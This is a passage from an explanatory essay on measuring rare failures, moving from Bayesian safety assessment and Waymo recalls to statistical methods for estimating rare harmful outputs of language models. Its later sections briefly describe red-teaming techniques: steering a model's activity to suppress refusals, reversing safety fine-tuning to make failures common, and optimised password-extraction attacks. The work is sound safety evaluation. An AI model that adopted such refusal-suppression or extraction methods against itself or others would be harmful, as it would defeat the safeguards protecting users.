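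The next step is to find the prior that makes a clean record least reassuring. If the car meets its target, the worst assumption is that it only just does so, because a still safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. If the car is worse than human drivers, the worst assumption is that it is only slightly worse, because a very dangerous car would soon reveal itself. The worst prior therefore puts 90% of the probability at ε and 10% just above p. After n miles without a death, the guaranteed confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

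C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

where θ is the prior confidence, here 0.9. A car that only just meets the target has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 47% chance. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.893 and 0.047, and 0.893 is 95% of the total. The assessor therefore reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical distance.

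Most of that saving comes from the prior. With 10% initial confidence in the target, the required distance is 476 million miles. With 50% it is 273 million, almost the same as the classical bound, and with 95% the car needs no test. To be 90% confident of a hundredfold improvement before any road testing is a strong belief, since even Waymo's rate of serious crashes is only about twenty times lower than the human rate.

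Under this method, one death during the test raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical rule. This is because the assessor's belief allows a car that meets its target to be almost perfect. If such cars are almost perfect, a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the target. Even without a death, more driving can't support a claim of a rate below ε, since the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

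The worst prior is a cautious reading of the beliefs the assessor has stated. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that it is not what the assessor believes. The worst prior also changes with the claim, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that an assessor who reuses one claim's worst prior for another will get results that are too optimistic.

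### Adding the old version's miles

To carry evidence over, an assessor states a confidence θ that the old version meets the target, again 90%, and a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. In the worst case the two doubts add up, so the initial confidence that the new version meets the target is θ + φ − 1. If φ is 80%, this is 70%.

The table shows how many clean miles the new version must drive to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The figures come from the formula in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which reports the 177 million figure as around 170 million.

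| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed if the old version has driven none | New miles needed after 69 million clean old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |
| 50% | 310 million | 303 million |

An assessor who is certain that the new version is an improvement can count every old mile as a new one. At 99% confidence, the 69 million old miles reduce the new miles required by 60 million, but at 80% the reduction is only 17 million. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for bug fixes, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. At 50%, the new version would have to drive farther than the classical test requires, even though that test ignores the old version.

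The assessor in the 80% row needs 177 million miles, while one who disregarded the old version and was 90% confident that the new one met the target would need only 69 million. The assessor in the table needs more because their confidence in the new version comes entirely from their confidence in the old one, and is lower.

A longer clean record for the old version can't remove doubt about the update. At 80% confidence, the new version needs at least 161 million miles of its own, however far the old one has driven. At 99%, about 93 million old miles are enough to release the new version without testing it, but beyond about 14 billion old miles it needs testing again. So much clean driving suggests that the old version was far better than its target, and nothing the assessor has stated rules out the new version being bad in exactly that case.

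Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience gives no reason to think an excellent old version makes a bad successor likely. They reply that an absurd worst-case prior often means the assessor has left out or misstated a relevant belief. The prior may also be an extreme version of something plausible, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

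### Replacements, improvements and new surroundings

Littlewood and colleagues studied systems that act only when called on, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most 0.1% of calls, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before testing, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 11%. Ten successful tests lower this bound to 0.5% and a thousand lower it to 0.104%, but no number of tests brings it below 0.1%. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 successful tests lower the bound to about 0.0037%.

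They also warn against using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This prior can be too optimistic, although it gives the new system no credit for being better, because an improvement could turn a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is much more likely to pass a long test. In one of their examples, after 100,000 successful tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is about three times the figure obtained with this prior.

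Salako and colleagues considered the case where the assessor also has direct confidence in the new version. They round the human death rate to one per 100 million miles and assume 90% confidence that each version meets a target a hundred times lower. Assessed alone, a version would need 75.5 million clean miles. If the old version has already driven that far and the assessor is 95% confident in the improvement, the new version would need 51 million by their formula. The requirement is lowest, at 17 million miles, when the old version has driven about 460 million.

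If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is an improvement, the new version would need 88 million miles, more than if the assessor had ignored the old version's miles. A clean record for the old version rules out the cases in which it was bad and the new one good, and in the worst case those cases contributed to the assessor's confidence in the new version. The old miles therefore help only if the assessor is more confident in the improvement than in either version meeting its target.

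Two later papers apply the approach to vehicles that change. Salako and Muhammad briefly report that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) extended the earlier results on how safe operation before a change can support an argument for safety after it. A 2024 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini added prior confidence that the software has no faults, and found that earlier operation can strengthen a claim when there is little data from after the change.

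Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2026) kept the car the same and changed its surroundings, from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

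The paper's confidence figures appear too high. After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, it reports a worst-case confidence of 90%, but a prior that satisfies all its stated conditions gives only 85%. The figure of 120 is therefore a rough guide. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

These calculations also assume that the old version had no failures of the kind being counted. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, so the results would apply to its record only if the assessor counted a narrower event, such as deaths the car caused. Salako and colleagues add that engineers usually fix safety-critical software after a failure and then do a new assessment. If that assessment ignores what the failure revealed about the old assumptions, it may be too optimistic.

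### Confidence bootstrapping

An assessor can ask whether a car is safe enough for the next few months, rather than for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for airliners. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but 100 million to a billion flights in service. The test flights may support confidence in the first six months of service with a small fleet, but not in all the flights that could follow. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

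Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised this for driverless cars in 2022 as "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, a company releases its cars in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate the minimum probability that the next stage will pass without a failure. The company limits the risk while it knows little about the car, and that minimum rises as the cars drive more miles without a failure.

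A simplified form of the method shows why it can work. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, but has no opinion about how unsafe it is if it does have them. The table compares two probabilities of further failure-free driving: the lowest one possible under any prior that fits this belief, and the one that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives for an observer with no prior opinion.

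| Further distance | No prior opinion | 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean distance so far | 91% | 99.6% |
| The same distance again | 50% | 97.4% |
| Ten times the distance | 9% | 92.7% |

A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage can therefore always guarantee at least a 97.4% chance that the next stage will be free of failures. Ten such stages multiply the mileage about a thousandfold. At the start, however, the company can guarantee only about a 90% chance of completing all ten without a failure, because the car may have a fault too rare to show up in the early stages. Bootstrapping limits how many people an unsafe car can harm before anyone finds out, but some may still be harmed.

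It is hard to believe that a driverless car has no dangerous faults, but an assessor could be 90% confident that its failure rate is extremely low. The figures would barely change for distances much shorter than the average distance between failures at that rate. The assessor would still need some justification from before the first stage for that 90% confidence.

Updates are a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that the same software drives every stage. If the assessor is 99% confident that each update makes the car no worse, each one can lower the initial 90% by one percentage point. After a year of weekly updates, as little as 38% might remain, before allowing for any clean miles driven that year. A company would gain more from bootstrapping if it made fewer safety-related updates and drove farther between them.

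### Where a cautious prior is not enough

CBI makes conservative assumptions about the prior, but its results can still be optimistic if the statistical model is wrong. The calculations so far treat every mile or test as independent, though failures can come in clusters. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let each test result depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, where every result repeats the previous one, a million successful tests are no better evidence than one. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and show how to include the assessor's doubt about independence.

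Some logs also omit the type of failure. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this omission matters for software that monitors a driverless car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening when a plan is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a missed danger). Salako and Muhammad used the same target and 90% prior confidence as the road-testing example but counted decisions instead of miles.

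Omitting the type of failure from the log makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. Suppose it fails once after 900 billion correct decisions. If the log doesn't give the type of failure, the assessor can regain the earlier confidence after about 10 billion more correct decisions, but if it does, the assessor may need about 10 trillion. The 10 trillion figure assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least one in 10¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of correct decisions is enough.

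A belief about a monitor's total failure rate doesn't restrict how its failures divide between false alarms and missed dangers. A monitor that meets its target might produce false alarms but almost never miss a danger. If the log records a missed danger, the monitor being assessed is probably not a good monitor of this kind. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can't draw that conclusion. Using the most cautious prior with a log that omits failure types therefore gives a more optimistic answer than a cautious analysis of the complete log.

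When the failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the guaranteed confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Using the lowest value restores the guarantee, but that value may be too pessimistic to be useful. A company can avoid much of the problem by recording the type of each failure when it happens, though classifying an intervention may again depend on simulation.

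The sizes of these gaps depend on extreme priors and an illustrative target, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert the monitor's failure rate into crashes per mile. An infinite requirement means the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a very bad possibility, not that a real monitor could never regain trust. Their results also apply only between significant software updates. To use a detailed log from the old version to assess the new one, the assessor would still need a justified probability that the update made the monitor no worse.

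## Releasing and monitoring vehicles while unknown hazards remain

No company can drive, test or simulate enough before release to rule out unknown hazards. Regulators therefore ask companies to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and then to watch for evidence that the argument was wrong. Releasing cars in stages, as in confidence bootstrapping, limits the harm if the argument is wrong.

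### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company starts with a main claim, such as "these robotaxis are acceptably safe on the streets of Austin", and divides it into claims narrow enough to support with evidence. One might be that a car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out. The evidence could include simulations, track tests and recordings of real encounters with buses. The company also has to explain why that evidence is enough and state its assumptions, for instance that Austin's buses look like the ones in its tests.

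UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls to consider, which help a company catch problems its competitors have already met. Someone independent of the developers then checks the argument in the safety case. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a technology.

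UL 4600 relies partly on safety performance indicators to catch hazards nobody has listed. These are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. For the school-bus claim, an indicator could be how often the company's cars pass a school bus with its stop arm out. If they do so more often than the safety case allows, the company has to revisit its argument even if no car has hit a child, so the warning comes much earlier than it would from an injury rate. But somebody has to choose the indicators, and one for stop arms would not have detected a robotaxi driving off with a pedestrian underneath.

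### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. The other is a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require simulation, track tests and road tests before approval, monitoring afterwards, and a safety case covering the entire driving task. The company's audited safety management system (its procedures for managing safety) must cover the driving system's whole life. UN News reports that the car must carry a data recorder and that the company must show its simulations are credible.

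Several of these requirements could help with situations that nobody has foreseen and so nobody can write a test for. The car must be able to fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, when it can't continue. Draft guidance from spring 2026 (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) lets assessors run their own tests at the edge of the ODD or outside it, which can show whether the car detects that it has left the conditions it was built for. If the car contributes to a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause and show how it has dealt with it. After release, the manufacturer must report "critical occurrences".

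The checks before approval miss some of the same hazards as the company, because assessors choose their tests partly based on the scenarios in the company's safety case. The draft guidance on coverage tells companies to consider the operating environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but acknowledges that none of these alone can establish coverage.

Monitoring after release has a different weakness, which is that a company may lose the chance to act early if it waits for data on how frequent and severe a problem is. SAE International proposed guidance that counts a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. That fits the usual definition of risk, but an unknown hazard often first appears as a few odd incidents in which nobody is hurt.

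The working group also listed remote assistance as a topic that the original versions do not address. This is a large omission for robotaxis, which depend on remote assistance when their software can't handle a situation.

### Defences on the road

A car will encounter some hazards before its developers know about them, so it needs ways to limit the damage. The simplest is to keep it out of conditions it can't handle. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It had no permanent fix when it recalled them, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. Such limits work however the software would behave in the water, but Waymo could impose them only after learning that floods were a problem.

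A car can also try to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points, with dry roads in one cluster and wet roads in another. A frozen road lies far from both, so software that measures distance from the training data has a good chance of flagging it. A damp road without puddles lies between the clusters, and the car may treat it as completely dry or completely wet. New combinations of familiar things, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign, are even harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

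A car that detects a problem can stop, but the safest place to stop depends on the road. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street is usually harmless. On a freeway, stopping in a lane of moving traffic is dangerous, and pulling onto the shoulder may block an ambulance.

The car can also ask a remote assistant. Koopman identifies four ways in which this can fail:

- The car doesn't ask for help, because it hasn't detected that it needs any.
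- The assistant doesn't understand the scene. After a collision, for instance, someone may have to watch the preceding seconds to learn whether a person lying in the road tripped or was hit.
- The assistant has too little time or control. It can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
- The assistant gives a wrong answer that the car has no way to correct.

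All four steps have to go right. Suppose a car asks for help in 90% of the situations where it needs it, and each of the other three steps succeeds 99% of the time. The car and its assistants then resolve about 87% of those situations. Even if the other three steps always succeeded, this would rise only to 90%, because the car doesn't ask for help in the remaining 10%. An event such as a power cut may also overwhelm the assistants by making hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

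Koopman's claim that every incident in the news is a failure of one of these four steps is too broad to be much use as a diagnosis. NHTSA's *Investigation* covers a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo. An assistant would have had too little time to help, so any remedy would have to be in how the car drives near a school.

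### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were already programmed to do this, and they also had a feature for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. These two behaviors did not conflict noticeably until an update on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software determined that they were blocking it. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

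The fault illustrates why an old version's record may not apply to a new one. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not have exposed a fault that appeared only with the August release. The engineers could also change the effect of the feature for priority vehicles without modifying the feature itself.

Waymo released the update widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known incident on 22 September. A car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing near students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents were likely to have occurred, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*.

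Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November. By then no car had hit anyone, but the police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, about one for every 1.2 million miles the fleet had driven since the first citation.

The Austin school district, whose buses have cameras, had counted 19 violations by then. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated its software (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*), though some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).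 Waymo refused to suspend service, saying its fixes were sufficient, Axios reported on 5 December in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo filed the recall five days later.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

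This was Koopman's fourth kind of failure. The car stopped and waited for an answer, so it did not repeat the mistake Waymo had described in its recall filing, but the children faced the same danger. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. Human drivers often commit this offence, and Waymo considered how often before deciding on the recall.

By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall has fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will also investigate what caused the incidents.

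Press accounts of the Austin figures conflict. Wilson (2026) says in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that all 19 violations happened after the fix, but Topka was already citing that number a week after Waymo finished installing it. At most nine of Austin's 23 violations happened after 5 November 2025. The majority NHTSA cites presumably includes later incidents or incidents outside Austin.

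Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the recalled fix didn't, though schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way (Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*). Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on 8 June to recall the software.

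Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible reasons: the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second resembles the school-bus fault, in which the sensible aim of keeping out of the bus's way overrode a more important one.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and its cars later returned to the freeways. They entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to get past police cars that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

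On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV also cited the restrictions and corrections that had followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person in the car.

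Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November, it filed two more recalls. The first was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which Waymo attributed to "unusual circumstances" and said had caused no collisions or injuries. The second was for intersections where a person is directing traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, something had temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for intersections on 6 November. Four days later, one of its cars tried to overtake the police on Interstate 280. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

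Waymo points out that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison leaves out freeways, so it is not evidence about the freeway driving that concerned the DMV. None of the 11 entries into closures in October and November led to a collision, but this is only mildly reassuring. Even if the entries were independent, a collision rate as high as 24% per entry would be compatible with seeing none. Several cars sometimes drove into the same closure, which makes the evidence weaker. A collision at freeway speed with someone repairing the road would probably be fatal, so the DMV had good reason to act before one happened.

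### Recalls as evidence

Recall notices have become one of the best public sources on driverless cars' specific faults. In its school-bus filing, Waymo reported that a new way of predicting traffic had interfered with an old feature, a fault that a crash rate wouldn't reveal. The filings also give the dates when the company noticed a problem, found its cause and changed the software.

They are a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are. A recall usually lists every car with the affected software, whether or not it ever misbehaved, so the number of vehicles reflects the size of the fleet. This also explains most of the differences between the published counts:

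| Date | Action | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First school-bus investigation | About 2,000 | Early estimate |
| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 | Fifth-generation systems with the faulty software |
| June 2026 | Work-zone recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation systems |
| November 2026 | School-bus recall query | 2,895 | Presumably cars from the 2025 recall that are still in use |
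| November 2026 | Closed-lane and manual-traffic recalls | 4,488 in each | The whole fleet, fifth and sixth generation |

The Machine Record, a register of incidents, notes a press report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, which appears to repeat the June figure. St-Pierre (2026) writes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the school-bus query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own vehicles. That is correct for a fleet of 3,871, but the share is 65% for a fleet of 4,488.

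The date of a recall can also be misleading, because the company may have replaced the software months earlier. In May 2025, Waymo recalled software that it had replaced the previous November (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025)). Waymo also thought it had fixed the school-bus software before it filed that recall. It argues that the recall process doesn't suit software that it improves continually, and the process was designed for cars that owners have to take to a garage. But the process also gives NHTSA a formal way to ask whether a fix worked, which is more important when the company can declare a problem solved before the public has heard of it.

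Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first school-bus incident, and Austin could count the later ones because its buses had cameras. A fault that breaks no obvious rule and happens where nobody is filming is less likely to lead to a recall.

### Whether the fixes worked

The school-bus fix may have helped a great deal without making Waymo's cars reliable. Most of the known incidents came after the fix, but the cars also drove much farther after it than before. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. Between the fix and the opening of NHTSA's query, the fleet drove about ten times as far as in those nine weeks, or about eight times as far excluding the summer holidays. If there were twice as many incidents after the fix as before, the rate per mile in term time would still have fallen by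 about three-quarters.

We can't make even this rough comparison for the work zones, because Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage for the months before and after the June update. We know only that its cars still entered closed lanes after the update.

Both cases involved familiar hazards. School buses and roadworks would be on any list of scenarios, and the developers had presumably tested both. But a single familiar hazard can involve several unknown unsafe scenarios.

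This suggests that fixing one fault does not remove the whole family of related faults. If it did, the June update should have prevented most later entries into closed lanes. Instead, the DMV found the problem recurring within five months. Waymo may be right that the later circumstances were unusual, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will regularly meet unusual circumstances.

A more hopeful reading is that the updates fixed most of the problem and the remaining incidents had separate causes, such as the assistant's wrong answer in Austin. Waymo could provide much of the evidence for deciding between these readings by publishing how many stopped school buses and closed lanes its cars encountered before and after each fix, and how often they responded wrongly.

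## Measuring rare failures in general-purpose AI models

An AI developer that replaces one model with another needs to compare how often the system went wrong before and after the change, as Waymo needed to after its school-bus fix. The statistical methods are nearly the same, but the developer measures exposure in conversations instead of miles, or in tasks if the model works as an agent, which takes actions such as editing files as well as answering questions.

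### Conversations instead of miles

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30 million representative conversations with no cases of a behaviour to show, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than one in ten million. Even at that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would have about 100 cases a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, for this reason, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in use.

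Conversations are much easier to collect than miles of driving. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, so it needs more than a year to cover 275 million miles. An AI service that handles about 6 million conversations an hour collects 30 million in about five hours. A developer can also run test conversations in parallel before release, without the risks of road testing. However, conversations are harder to judge. A crash is usually obvious, but somebody has to read a conversation to decide whether the behaviour being measured occurred. At one minute each, 30 million conversations would take a person about 250 working years, so developers use other AI models as judges.

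Published tests are often far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model misgrades work less than about once in 930 runs.

### Comparing a model with its successor

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one per million conversations with the old model, and the developer wants to detect a rise to two per million. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. If it already knows the old rate λ₀, and the new model's true rate is λ₁, the number of conversations it needs with the new model is

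n = ((z_α√λ₀ + z_β√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀))²

With z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842, this is about 8 million. (Kalra and Paddock's formula uses λ₁ under both square roots, which would give 12 million here.) An exact Poisson calculation gives about 9 million, and 15 or more cases would signal a rise.

If the developer has to estimate both rates, chance affects both counts, and the number of conversations needed from each model is

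n = (λ₀ + λ₁) × ((z_α + z_β) / (λ₁ − λ₀))²

For a doubling this is about 19 million. Smaller rises need far more:

| Rise from one per million | Conversations if the old rate is known | Conversations from each model if both are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| To 2 per million | 8 million | 19 million |
| To 1.5 per million | 29 million | 62 million |
| To 1.1 per million | 640 million | 1.3 billion |

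These figures are for a single behaviour. A developer that tracks 20 behaviours would expect an average of one false alarm per release even if nothing had changed. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%, it could allow a risk of only 0.25% for each behaviour, which raises the 19 million to about 40 million.

A small comparison that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which uses an AI judge to score the severity of models' errors, found no significant difference in the shape of the severity distribution between DeepSeek v3.1 and its successor, v3.2. But it calculates its rates per million from a set of 4,000 queries. The best models made about 3,000 serious errors per million queries, or 12 in 4,000. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 6,200 queries to each model.

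### Extrapolating from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other conversations came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. The paper uses the highest values of p in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest value in a much larger one.

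The researchers convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly linearly with the score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of this probability rises from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in queries gives a forecast for the riskiest query of about one in 460 among 10,000 queries, one in 60 among 100,000 and one in 15 among a million.

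Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores.

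The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, but it can fail even when they do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested it on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The risk was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested.

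One cause, which Koopman's long list also illustrates, is that the sample lacks a rare kind of input. The researchers demonstrated this with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the fitted line described only the weaker attacks. A sample of 891 usually contained at least one.

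Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained the model on many such samples until the line predicted its worst cases better, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game. A gentler version of the training cut the error about threefold on the toxic prompts. They tested the trained models only on kinds of input that the training had included, so the training may not help with a kind that nobody has thought of.

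### Making a rare output common enough to count

Repeated sampling is a slow way to measure a tiny elicitation probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified form of the problem: how often very small models, given random text, would produce one particular word or piece of a word. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured these rates with 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

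One approach, importance sampling, used inputs chosen to make the word more likely. The other recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without needing to find any that made the word more likely. It split each recording into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling.

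Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out weaknesses in both importance sampling and the recombination method. For the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate because the two parts it recombines are not really independent. Their alternative applies importance splitting to the network's internal activity. It was usually more accurate than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the recombination method because it tends to overestimate the risk.

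In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from ordinary chat models. They first showed that testing one answer per question can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

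To get harmful answers more often, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then reweighted the results. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of helping to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million for one wording and 28% for another with the same meaning. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm the first figure, but the difference is so large that any estimate from a single wording is a poor guide to real use.

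Reichherzer and colleagues' method, ALE, comes closest to a comparison of a model with its successor. It estimates the failure rates of a model M and a version N that developers have trained further to make a failure rarer. Both models assign a probability to each possible next word. The researchers create a series of artificial models with probabilities

log p_α = log p_M + α (log p_M − log p_N) + a constant

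Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Raising α further more than undoes the effect of the training, until the failure is common enough to count.

In one example, the researchers had trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, it wrote an insecure version in 124 of 1,024 runs. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α decreases, so the researchers could extend that line back to estimate the failure rates of M and N. They calculated the line's slope from the probabilities of the 124 failing outputs, so they needed to judge only one batch of outputs. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

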